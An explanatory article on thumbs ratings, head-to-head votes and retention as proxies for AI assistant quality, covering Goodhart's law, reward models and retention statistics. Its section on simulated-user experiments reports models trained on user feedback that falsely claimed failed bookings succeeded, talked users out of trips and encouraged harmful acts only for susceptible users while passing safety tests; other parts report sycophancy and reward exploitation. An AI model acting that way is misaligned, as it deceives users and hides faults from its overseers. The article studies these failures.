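# Approval ratings and user retention as signals of AI quality

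## What each signal records and where it is used

Approval ratings and user retention are two kinds of evidence about the quality of an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers people in conversation. An approval rating is a user's judgment of an answer when it arrives, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Retention is the share of users who are still using a product a stated time after a starting point, such as thirty days after they signed up. Developers use both because most requests to an assistant have no correct answer to check against. Software can check a sum or run code, but nobody can check a condolence letter or marriage advice that way, so developers have to ask users or watch what they do.

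Web companies met this problem first, and in 2010 *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*, by the Google researchers Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, proposed the HEART framework, which stands for happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success. Much of its vocabulary carries over to assistants. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes, clicks or sessions. Task success is whether users achieved what they came for, judged by the outcome rather than by whether they liked it. Happiness comes closest to reported satisfaction, which is what users say about a product in a survey after using it. Conversational products need two more terms. Momentary approval is a user's immediate reaction to one answer or conversation. Considered welfare is how well a person's life goes, judged by their own reflection or by well-being measures rather than by what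 they click or return to.

### One exchange, followed for a year

Suppose a user with no other job to go to writes that their manager has humiliated them again, and asks whether to quit tomorrow. The assistant answers warmly that they deserve better and that quitting sounds like the right decision.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives nearly this case as an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when this is not warranted. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that about 6% of the conversations it sampled in March and April 2026 sought personal guidance, and that 26% of those concerned work and careers. Its automatic classifier labeled 9% of the guidance conversations sycophantic.

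Users can rate an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below it, but most don't. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), a study of the logs of two AI research assistants, found thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of the reports the tools wrote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) drew on 42,857 rated Claude interactions from October 2024, of which 75.7% had a thumbs-up. It warned that raters select themselves and that their conversations may differ from ordinary ones. The 75.7% therefore can't be taken as the share of all Claude's answers that please users.

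Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a particular answer, but the rating is less closely tied to that answer than it appears. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and reacted only to the concrete answer that followed. They also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people were saying thanks and good night. If an assistant began by asking our user how many months' rent they had saved, the question would probably get no rating, even if it was the useful part.

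A product can also show the user two answers together, such as the warm one and another that suggests finding a new job first, and ask which is better. This is a head-to-head vote. Unlike with thumbs ratings, the same person compares both answers to the same question on the same evening. Nie and colleagues report that the ratio of positive to negative thumbs varied widely with the kind of conversation, which made romantic role-play and image requests hardly comparable. But a vote is only relative, so one of two bad answers still wins, and the user casts it before acting on either piece of advice.

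A user's next message can serve as a signal without a feedback button. Meta's engineers logged whether each user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a response, which gives a reading for every user. The reading is hard to interpret because our user may be content and close the app to draft a resignation letter, which is logged as a stop, or may write back "are you sure? I have two children", which is logged as a continuation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would run more than twice as long. That extra length is not a sign of good answers, though the correlation doesn't show that the messages caused it, since people already deep in such a conversation may both write that way and stay longer.

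Retention records whether a user comes back, such as the next day or a month later. After a month, it is hard to attribute to any one answer, because the user has received dozens of others and may have switched to a rival product or cancelled a subscription they can no longer afford. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which concerns a mental-health chatbot named Ash, addresses this by having a model read a finished dialogue and predict the probability that the user returns. The prediction applies to the whole dialogue and does not record whether the user actually came back.

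Surveys sent some weeks later are about the product, not the particular conversation. The answers are more considered than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but people who have stopped using the product are unlikely to respond. Developers rarely learn the eventual outcome, such as whether the user has a better job or is deep in debt a year later. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts do not show how people acted on guidance or whom they would have asked instead, and suggests interviewing them afterwards. Even a complete record of the year would not show whether the advice caused the outcome, because the user might have quit their job anyway.

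| Signal | Delay | Who supplies it | Tied to one answer? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Seconds to minutes | The few users who choose to rate | Yes, loosely | Silent users; whether the advice was sound |
| Head-to-head vote | Seconds to minutes | Users who see two answers and choose | Yes, relative to the other answer | Whether either answer was good; what follows from it |
| Next message | Minutes | Every user, by acting | Partly; earlier turns also matter | Why the person went on or stopped |
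| Return next day | A day | Every user, by acting | No; at best to a conversation | Whether need, habit or satisfaction brought them back |
| Return next month | A month | Every user, by acting | No | The part any single answer played; benefit to the user |
| Survey answer | Days to months | Users who agree to respond | Rarely | People who left; effects the user has not noticed |
| Outcome a year later | A year | The person, if someone follows up | Only with a comparison group | What would have happened without the advice |

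### Reward, launch metric and company goal

Any row of the table can enter a developer's work at three points, and the demands on it differ at each.

A training reward is a score that training pushes a model to raise. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, each with its own weight, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training therefore needs a reward for every response, including those that no user will ever read. A second model can provide one by learning to predict users' thumbs ratings or votes. A user's return after thirty days is far harder to use, because it comes late and can't be tied to a particular response. Nie and colleagues describe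 their engagement metrics as non-differentiable, which means that training cannot compute from a count of active users which way to adjust the model. Meta's engineers therefore trained reward models as a substitute for engagement, mainly on trained annotators' rankings of pairs of responses.

A launch metric is a measurement used to decide whether a trained model is released. It usually comes from an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. Here nobody has to trace a user's return to a particular answer. Chance decided who got which model, so a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the model as a whole. Meta typically gave each group 10% of traffic and compared them over seven days on two quantities. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the week in which a user was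 active at all, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the group's total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at least once. For both, the result is a percentage lift:

lift = 100 × (test group's mean ÷ control group's mean − 1)

Of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven showed a positive lift on both.

Depth can rise when users leave, because it averages messages over only the users who sent any. Suppose that in one week five users send 20 messages each and five send 4 each. Depth is 120 ÷ 10, or 12. If a new model drives the five light users away before they write anything, depth becomes 100 ÷ 5, or 20. That is a 67% increase, even though nobody used the model more and half the group abandoned it. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report the two together.

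A company goal describes what the firm thinks its product is for, and is less specific than either of these. For example, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) names both users doing what they came to do and users coming back. A goal can change a model or block a release only after someone turns it into a number.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are used both to evaluate models and to train them. In its A/B tests, OpenAI assesses a finished model using aggregate ratings from a small group of users, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI also used thumbs data as an additional training reward, which helped shape the model's behavior. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to receive more of them in the test, whether or not its advice has improved, so the test is no longer an independent check. Meta's engineers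 used predictions of thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation to help select good responses as training examples, but judged these predictions too easy to exploit as a direct reward.

### Why pushing on a proxy can break it

All these signals are proxies. A proxy is a quantity people measure because they can't measure the one they care about, or can't measure it soon enough. School marks are a proxy for learning, and a thumbs-up is a proxy for good advice. A proxy can be useful as long as people only observe it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this collapse happens.

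In regressional Goodhart, the mildest type, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise. Picking the answers with the highest M therefore selects partly for high G and partly for noise that happens to be high. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the expected G of an answer is half its M. An answer that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, which is still better than most answers.

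Extremal Goodhart is more serious. The link between proxy and goal was learned on ordinary cases, and optimizing the proxy moves the system to cases unlike them. Among ordinary replies to someone in distress, the warmer ones may well be better because they show that the assistant understood the problem. Continued training for warmth will produce replies warmer than any in the data, where the only way left to add warmth is to agree. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher alters the marks or an assistant ends every answer by asking for a thumbs-up. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people who have their own aims. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, a colonial government in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras for the money.

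Meta's version 12 looks like a case of the extremal kind. Before a launch, Nie and colleagues checked how often their reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's. Successful versions won between 50% and 65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from real users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, engagement breadth rose 0.05% and depth fell 2.9%. The version also used far more emojis. The team blamed overfitting and has since kept the win rate below 65%. This is a single failure, diagnosed by the developers themselves, and the engagement that the reward model failed to predict is itself a proxy.

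*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a proxy may show no fault under weak optimization and still fail under strong optimization. A signal that works well for choosing between two finished models may therefore be unsafe as a reward. Strong optimization does not always cause failure, however. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally describes the possible outcomes. In one, the proxy stays informative and optimizing it also brings the goal to its maximum, while in the "strong" case the goal falls to its minimum. Only evidence can show which outcome applies to thumbs ratings or to retention.

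### Approval, retention and welfare

Early figures suggest that momentary approval is only weakly related to retention. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scored the sentiment in programmers' prompts to a chat tool over four weeks and compared it with whether they came back in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. Sentiment in a prompt is not quite a rating, but the research-tool logs in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* also suggest a weak relationship: users who clicked links in a report were more likely to return than users who gave it a thumbs-up. Researchers try to address this problem with surrogates, which are quantities measured early that stand in for an outcome that takes a long time to observe.

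The other link, between retention and considered welfare, does not become more reliable when retention is measured over a longer period. The user who quit their job may open the assistant every day because it found them a better one, or because they are at home, worried, and have no one else to talk to. For some products, there is a good argument that retention and welfare go together. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* notes that a patient who never returns to a mental-health chatbot cannot benefit from it. It also reports that heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire, though this does not show that the use caused the improvement. Retention and welfare seem less closely related on online platforms. The expert review *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in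 Content Ranking* (2024) found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, but found that changes to ranking seldom have large effects on satisfaction or well-being.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models how this can happen. In the model, users make choices in the moment that they would not make on reflection, and the platform, though meant to serve them, observes only their engagement. Some users have long sessions but get very little out of them. Some changes to the platform steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. More engagement can leave users more or less happy depending on the kind of content that caused it, so engagement figures alone cannot show which has happened. Other researchers have studied users directly, by paying some of them to stop using a service or by following them for weeks.

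## How thumbs and head-to-head votes become a training reward

Users rate only a small share of answers, and they choose which ones. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on those ratings and use it to predict scores for all the other answers. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

### Fitting a score to the ratings

For head-to-head votes, the usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer y to a conversation x a single number, r(x, y). The difference between two such numbers sets the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

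P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of winning the vote. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To fit the model, developers compute −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) for every vote and adjust r to minimize the total. A vote adds only 0.13 to the total if the winning answer led by two points, but 2.13 if it trailed by two, so the votes that the model got wrong influence the fit most.

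Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. Scores from different conversations therefore have no common scale. Nie and colleagues at Meta had this problem when they tried to find difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team switched to picking prompts whose answers varied most in score.

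Thumbs arrive one at a time, with no second answer to subtract. Here developers can fit a yes/no classifier, which turns a number u(x, y) into the probability of a thumbs-up, p = σ(u(x, y)). Its loss for one answer is

−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

where s is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. As Nie and colleagues write the formula, "otherwise" includes silence, so an answer that nobody reacted to counts the same as one that somebody disliked.

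Both kinds of label are noisy, even when trained annotators supply them. Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers for how engaging they were. A reward model trained on such labels matched the label of one randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, compared with 59% for an untrained model. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the figures were 71% and 67%. Training had improved the model, but one annotator's labels were too noisy to show it. Reward models also go out of date. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 61% of annotators' choices in live chats in the last batch from that period, but only about 50%, no better than chance, in each of the next three batches.

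This is one reason to want ratings from users, who supply new ones every day. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that user feedback is free, allows continuous training without paid labeling, and could let a developer fit a model to individual tastes. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can also be linked, at least loosely, to a single answer, unlike a user's return a month later. A thumbs-down probably marks a real fault in most cases, since few people press it when an answer has served them well. Meta's engineers collected it as a sign of a poor, inaccurate or unhelpful response, but they didn't test that assumption.

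### What the weight on thumbs does

Developers call this score-driven training reinforcement learning. Since the total score usually combines several signals, the weight on each can decide which answer wins.

Suppose the total reward for a reply to the user who wants to quit their job tomorrow is a quality score plus w times the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Chance of thumbs-up | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 1 |
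|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quitting sounds like the right decision" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| "How many months' rent have you saved?" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.35 |

Training makes the question more likely at the low weight and the flattery more likely at the higher weight, although neither answer has changed. The switch happens at w = 0.5, the gap in quality (0.15) divided by the gap in thumbs (0.30).

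By that ratio, the flattering answer can win with less weight on thumbs when the quality gap is smaller. If the quality scores had differed by only 0.03, it would have won at any weight above 0.1. A wrong sum lowers the quality score a lot, so a modest weight on thumbs doesn't change which answer wins in arithmetic. The same weight can reverse the result on personal questions, where the quality score barely separates good advice from bad, even if the average over all prompts hardly changes.

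At w = 1, an even warmer reply with a quality of 0.55 and a 0.97 chance of a thumbs-up totals 1.52, which beats both answers in the table. Each round of training makes replies like it more common, so the next round starts from warmer replies.

### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Meta's engineers built yes/no classifiers for several signals from conversations with their AI characters. These included a thumbs-up (an emoji reaction to a message on these apps) and whether the user continued the conversation. Both looked promising at first because, in a small study, they ranked versions of the chat model in largely the same order as the main reward model did. But Nie and colleagues thought both were too easy to exploit as a direct reward because of four biases.

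Delayed feedback can distort the reward. Users often leave clarifying questions unrated, so the classifier learns to give those questions no reward, and Meta's thumbs models favored wordy answers instead. An assistant trained on such a score would stop asking clarifying questions, such as those about the user's savings, and write longer answers.

Users also give a thumbs-up while saying goodbye. The classifier attributes these ratings to the pleasantries, which Nie and colleagues connect with the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT.

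The third bias arises because approval rates differ across types of conversation. A classifier can get many labels right by recognizing the type, without judging the reply. If it does, it will give a good reply and a bad reply to the same message nearly the same score. Head-to-head votes avoid this problem because both replies belong to the same conversation, so whatever they share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

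Finally, satisfaction carries over from earlier turns, so someone who has enjoyed ten messages will probably react well to the eleventh, almost whatever it says. Meta's models gave too much weight to the mood of the preceding turns and too little to the quality of the last response.

Nie and colleagues describe the four biases briefly and don't measure their size. Their judgment still carries some weight because they rejected thumbs while pursuing engagement, their stated goal, rather than out of concern for users' welfare. They expected these signals to mislead training even by that standard, and they became more cautious after version 12 failed because it had overfitted a different reward model.

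Nie and colleagues did keep the two classifiers for a milder use called rejection sampling. For each prompt, existing models write several candidate answers, a scoring step keeps the best one if it passes a threshold, and the next chat model learns to imitate the answers that were kept. The thumbs and continuation scores helped to rank the candidates. A bad score does limited damage here because it can only affect the choice among answers that current models write, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score. They regard the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

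A better reward model would not remove every bad habit. In one test, Meta's engineers deleted all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The engineers traced this to the conversation histories in the training prompts, whose style the model copied and then exaggerated.

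### What Claude's users approve of

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, examines the kind of user ratings a reward model would learn from. Its researchers sampled over 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, call a partner toxic, or write a breakup message that the user sends word for word.

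Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test with only four levels.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was again above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief or acted on one, but well below it when they had acted or judged against their own values.

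The low ratings in that last group are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, such as a user writing that the message they had sent "wasn't me". People who regret following advice will rate it badly. The ratings do show that users can penalize bad advice once they have seen its effects, but only if the regret comes before the rating. A user who regrets the message a week later may already have left a thumbs-up, and a user who still believes the false story has no reason to complain.

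The study has limits besides the self-selection of raters. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers found consistent patterns across all subject areas, which counts against the objection that the baseline is low because it includes failed coding sessions. They also acknowledge that high ratings may reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

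Such conversations are a small part of the total. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential for false beliefs. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Developers also have little besides approval by which to judge conversations on these topics.

The researchers then tested whether a standard reward model used in practice, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, also favors disempowering replies as users do. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The reward model picked the best answer from increasingly large sets of these, and the researchers counted how often its pick was disempowering. If the model favored disempowering replies, that rate would have risen with the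 size of the set, because choosing from more answers gives the model more influence over the result.

The rate changed little. The standard reward model was therefore less biased than raw thumbs would suggest, but it gave no protection. The researchers warn that the prompts don't resemble normal use and that their automatic grader was noisy. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Choosing among 32 answers also applies much weaker pressure than a full run of reinforcement learning, which could still have a larger effect.

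### Experiments with simulated users

Williams and colleagues had already tried the stronger version in 2024, using simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. They used a method called KTO, which trains a model directly on examples marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers. In each round, the model answered simulated users, another language model rated the answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the model more likely to give answers like those with a thumbs-up. The updated model then went through the next round.

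In one setting the assistant had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, users rewarded support for drug use, violence or theft, and the assistant learned to give it within a few rounds.

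The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the rest appropriate advice. This danger is particular to user feedback, because a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

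Two countermeasures only partly worked. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings but left it steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

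These results show what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how common such feedback is. Williams and colleagues wrote the users' tendencies into the simulation, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The models are also old and small, though the harmful behavior also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. *Who's in Charge?* later provided some of the missing evidence when it found real users approving of answers that risked misleading them. By then, OpenAI had used thumbs as a reward in a public product, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

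Researchers have also questioned how much sycophancy comes from people's preferences. Developers usually train a model in stages, first on large amounts of text, then on curated example answers, and then on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed models with fully open training through every saved stage and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly in the first two. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed, because one group found sycophancy in models that had completed only the first stage, but a later test of OpenAI's models at that stage did not reproduce it. It also cites work showing that preference datasets reward answers that protect the user's self-image.

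These findings fit together if preference training often amplifies a tendency the model already has. In Williams and colleagues' political setting, for instance, the model agreed with users a great deal before any training on thumbs ratings, and more afterwards. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also describes a preference stage that relies on annotated pairs of answers, so its conclusion doesn't settle what happens when a developer adds a reward based on users' thumbs ratings.

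### When learning from users works

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied the conditions under which users' reactions improve a model. Its main subject was a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that shopped for simulated customers in a simulated store. The model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp varied the judge and followed 127 runs, some for a year.

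When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on unseen tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Training also worked, though less reliably, when the judge accepted only clear praise from customers who could see what they had received. Three of five runs reached between 54 and 61 after two weeks, and the other two hardly improved. Each of these runs learned from at most seven attempts, none of which was a failure. A model can evidently learn a lot from a small amount of well-informed approval, at least when the lesson is simple. Here it mostly had to learn to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out.

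The first serious problem arose when Kongsilp introduced customers who behaved more like real people and used a second small model to detect approval in their words. Some customers left with nothing but warmly thanked the assistant for trying, and the second model classified this as success. In three of five runs, the shopping model practically stopped buying anything after one night of training on between one and three such farewells.

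A stricter version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then scored close to the best possible level for two weeks, but their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Nearly all their lessons were correct, though there were only about two a day. Kongsilp could not establish why the scores fell.

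In a second test, the model worked in customer service, where success depended on changes to a database that customers never saw, so they sincerely thanked it for work it hadn't done. The second model read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on thanks fell from 23% to 4%. A version trained only on true successes fell to 13%, and with three runs of each, the gap between the two could be chance. The difference was clear on airline tasks, which both had practiced. The version trained on true successes completed 35% of them, and the one trained on thanks completed 2%.

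Like those customers, someone asking whether to quit tomorrow rates the advice before they can see its result. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, because all of Kongsilp's users were simulated and larger models may withstand a few bad lessons better. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning a purchase, cancelling a booking or repeating a request. These actions aren't influenced by politeness and can reveal a failure that the user couldn't see at first, but they come late and have their own biases.

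## How retention is measured and why people return

Retention has an advantage over thanks and thumbs-up ratings because people don't return to an assistant out of politeness. But two analysts can report different retention rates for the same users' activity, and some reasons for returning have little to do with the quality of the answers.

### Counting returns

Analysts start with a cohort, a group of people who began using a product in the same period. Day-N retention is the share of the cohort who are active N days after their first day:

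day-N retention = cohort members active on day N ÷ all cohort members

The developer decides whether "active" means opening the app or sending a message. A cohort curve plots this share against N.

Suppose ten people sign up for an assistant on day 0. Over the 30 days starting that day, two use it every day, three use it on eight days each, one uses it on two days, and four never return.

| Day | Active members | Retention |
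|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 30% |
| 14 | 2 | 20% |
| 28 | 4 | 40% |

Retention doubles from 20% on day 14 to 40% on day 28, although the product hasn't changed and nobody has joined, because two of the occasional users happened to open the app on day 28 and not on day 14. An analyst could instead count everyone who was active at least once from day 22 to day 28. If all three occasional users were active that week, four-week retention would be 50%. In a cohort of thousands, these chance fluctuations mostly average out, but the two definitions still give different results.

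*State of AI* (2026), a study of how people use models through the service OpenRouter, counts users as retained if they return in a later month, even after a break, so its retention curves can rise as well as fall.

The ratio of daily to monthly users (DAU/MAU) measures how often people use a product. It divides the average number of people active per day by the number active at least once in the month. The ten people above had 60 + 24 + 2 + 4 = 90 active days between them, or three people per day, so the ratio is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. The average member was active on nine of the 30 days, though none of the ten had a month like that. If the four who never returned hadn't signed up, the ratio would have been 48%, even though the product would have served nobody better. The ratio also can't show whether people stay, because a product that loses all its users every month and replaces them with equally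 active ones keeps the same ratio.

### Slow, hard to credit and slight

A developer who tests a new model on 30-day retention has to wait 30 days after the last user joins the test, and may have released another model by then.

It is harder to determine what brought a user back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) notes that a return follows many interactions, so credit for it is difficult to divide among the videos a user saw. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) partly addresses this by crediting a saved item, such as a recipe, only for returns in which the user opens it again. For an assistant, the closest equivalent would be a user reopening an old conversation about their job. Most returns can't be credited this way, because the user starts a new conversation about another subject.

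*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* describes how the developers of the mental-health chatbot Ash use a model to predict whether users will return. To compare assistants, they replay the opening of a real conversation to a simulated user and change only the assistant, so any difference in the prediction comes from the assistant.

Other parts of a product affect retention too. *AURO* (2023), a study of a short-video platform, found the retention signal noisy in live tests and sometimes influenced by other modules of the platform. It averaged return rates over seven days instead of relying on next-day returns. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) trains on near-term behavior, which arrives earlier and in much greater volume than retention data.

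An A/B test avoids the problem of credit, but it needs enough users to tell a small effect from chance. If a share p of each group returns and each group has n users, random error in the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n). Experimenters usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. For both to hold, d has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for n gives 15.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ d², and *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) explains that the usual rule of thumb rounds the factor up:

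n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ d² per group

A developer needs about 3.8 million users per group (16 × 0.24 ÷ 0.001²) to detect a rise in retention from 40% to 40.1%. If the test covers only new users and the product gains 50,000 a day, filling both groups takes about five months. Detecting a rise in the thumbs-up share from 60% to 61% takes about 38,000 ratings per group.

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.24 in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the size of the change. A one-point change in retention would be as easy to detect as a one-point change in thumbs. The rule therefore favors thumbs only if model updates change retention less than they change thumbs.

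Results from web companies suggest that effects on retention could be small. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Power Analysis is Essential* that changes in A/B tests typically move a metric by less than 1% of its value. At Airbnb, the average successful experiment in search improved bookings by 0.3%. The same relative gain would raise a 40% retention rate by 0.12 percentage points. These figures are only a rough guide, because a new model may change an assistant more than a redesigned page changes a website.

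Collecting enough ratings is also harder than the formula implies. At a rating rate of 2%, slightly above what the study of AI research tools found, it takes 1.9 million answers to get 38,000 ratings. The number of ratings needed rises if some users supply several, because ratings from the same person aren't independent.

Developers who run the test with too few users can miss a real effect. They also tend to overestimate the effects they do find, because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance in a small test. Kohavi and his co-authors examined a published claim, based on 919 visits, that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. They repeated the test on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each and estimated gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none clearly different from zero.

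*SERM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new search-ranking model on a large social platform, with about 70 million users in each group. Retention over 14 days rose by 0.0359% (p = 0.0278, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). Negative feedback fell by 1.2%, about 34 times as much. The retention result is the weakest of the four reported and would not pass a standard correction for testing four metrics at once.

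Wang and colleagues don't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. A relative gain seems more likely, because for a simple yes-or-no rate with this many users, a gain of 0.0359 percentage points would have produced a p-value below 0.0001. On a base of 40%, a relative gain of 0.0359% would be 0.014 percentage points, and under the rule, a test would need about 186 million users per group to detect it. The researchers consider changes of 0.01% meaningful because their platform has so many users, but few developers could detect a change that small.

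### Six reasons to come back

Suppose the user who asked whether to quit their job still opens the assistant most days six months later. They may do so because it keeps helping them, for instance with job applications and difficult emails. Developers hope this is the reason, and if they're right, the user's return is good evidence of quality on those tasks. *State of AI* similarly argues that some groups of users, which it calls foundational cohorts, keep using a model despite newer releases because it was the first to solve their problem.

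The same study reports that early users build a model into their software and routines, which makes it hard to switch. A user will stay with the worse of two products if the better one isn't worth the effort of switching. Stored memory has a similar effect in an ordinary chat app. Our user's assistant has stored their work history, their debts and their children's names, and they would have to give a rival all of this again. Memory can improve the answers, but it can also keep users after the answers have become worse than a rival's. A developer could separate these two effects by giving randomly chosen users an easy way to take their stored memory elsewhere. If many of them left, the effort of switching had been keeping them.

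Habitual use mostly reflects a product's past quality. Someone who opens an app over breakfast because they have done so for months probably found it good enough when the habit formed. Retention among such users can therefore hold steady for a while after the product gets worse, and a short A/B test on them will understate the damage.

Some users return because they feel attached to the assistant. They may value its company, and others shouldn't dismiss that, but their return is poor evidence that the assistant's advice is sound. Attachment can also lower a better model's scores if users miss the old one's manner.

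A user with no one else to ask may return to an assistant they think is mediocre. Someone who is on a waiting list for therapy or can't afford a lawyer is comparing the assistant with no help at all. Their return shows only that they expect it to be better than nothing.

At work, the employer often chooses which assistant people use. An employee may use the company's assistant every day because the company has blocked the alternatives, and a contract renewal reflects the judgment of whoever bought the assistant.

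People can also leave because a product worked. If our user finds a job they like, they may have no more questions about work. A developer who counts that departure as a failure would rank good career advice below advice that leaves the problem unsolved. Short-term retention can also mislead for products people need only occasionally, such as tax software, because even a delighted user has no reason to come back the next week.

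### A user with two selves

Even when people freely choose to keep using a product, that may not be what they want on reflection. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this idea mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

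In the model, a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and whose interests count as the user's welfare. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
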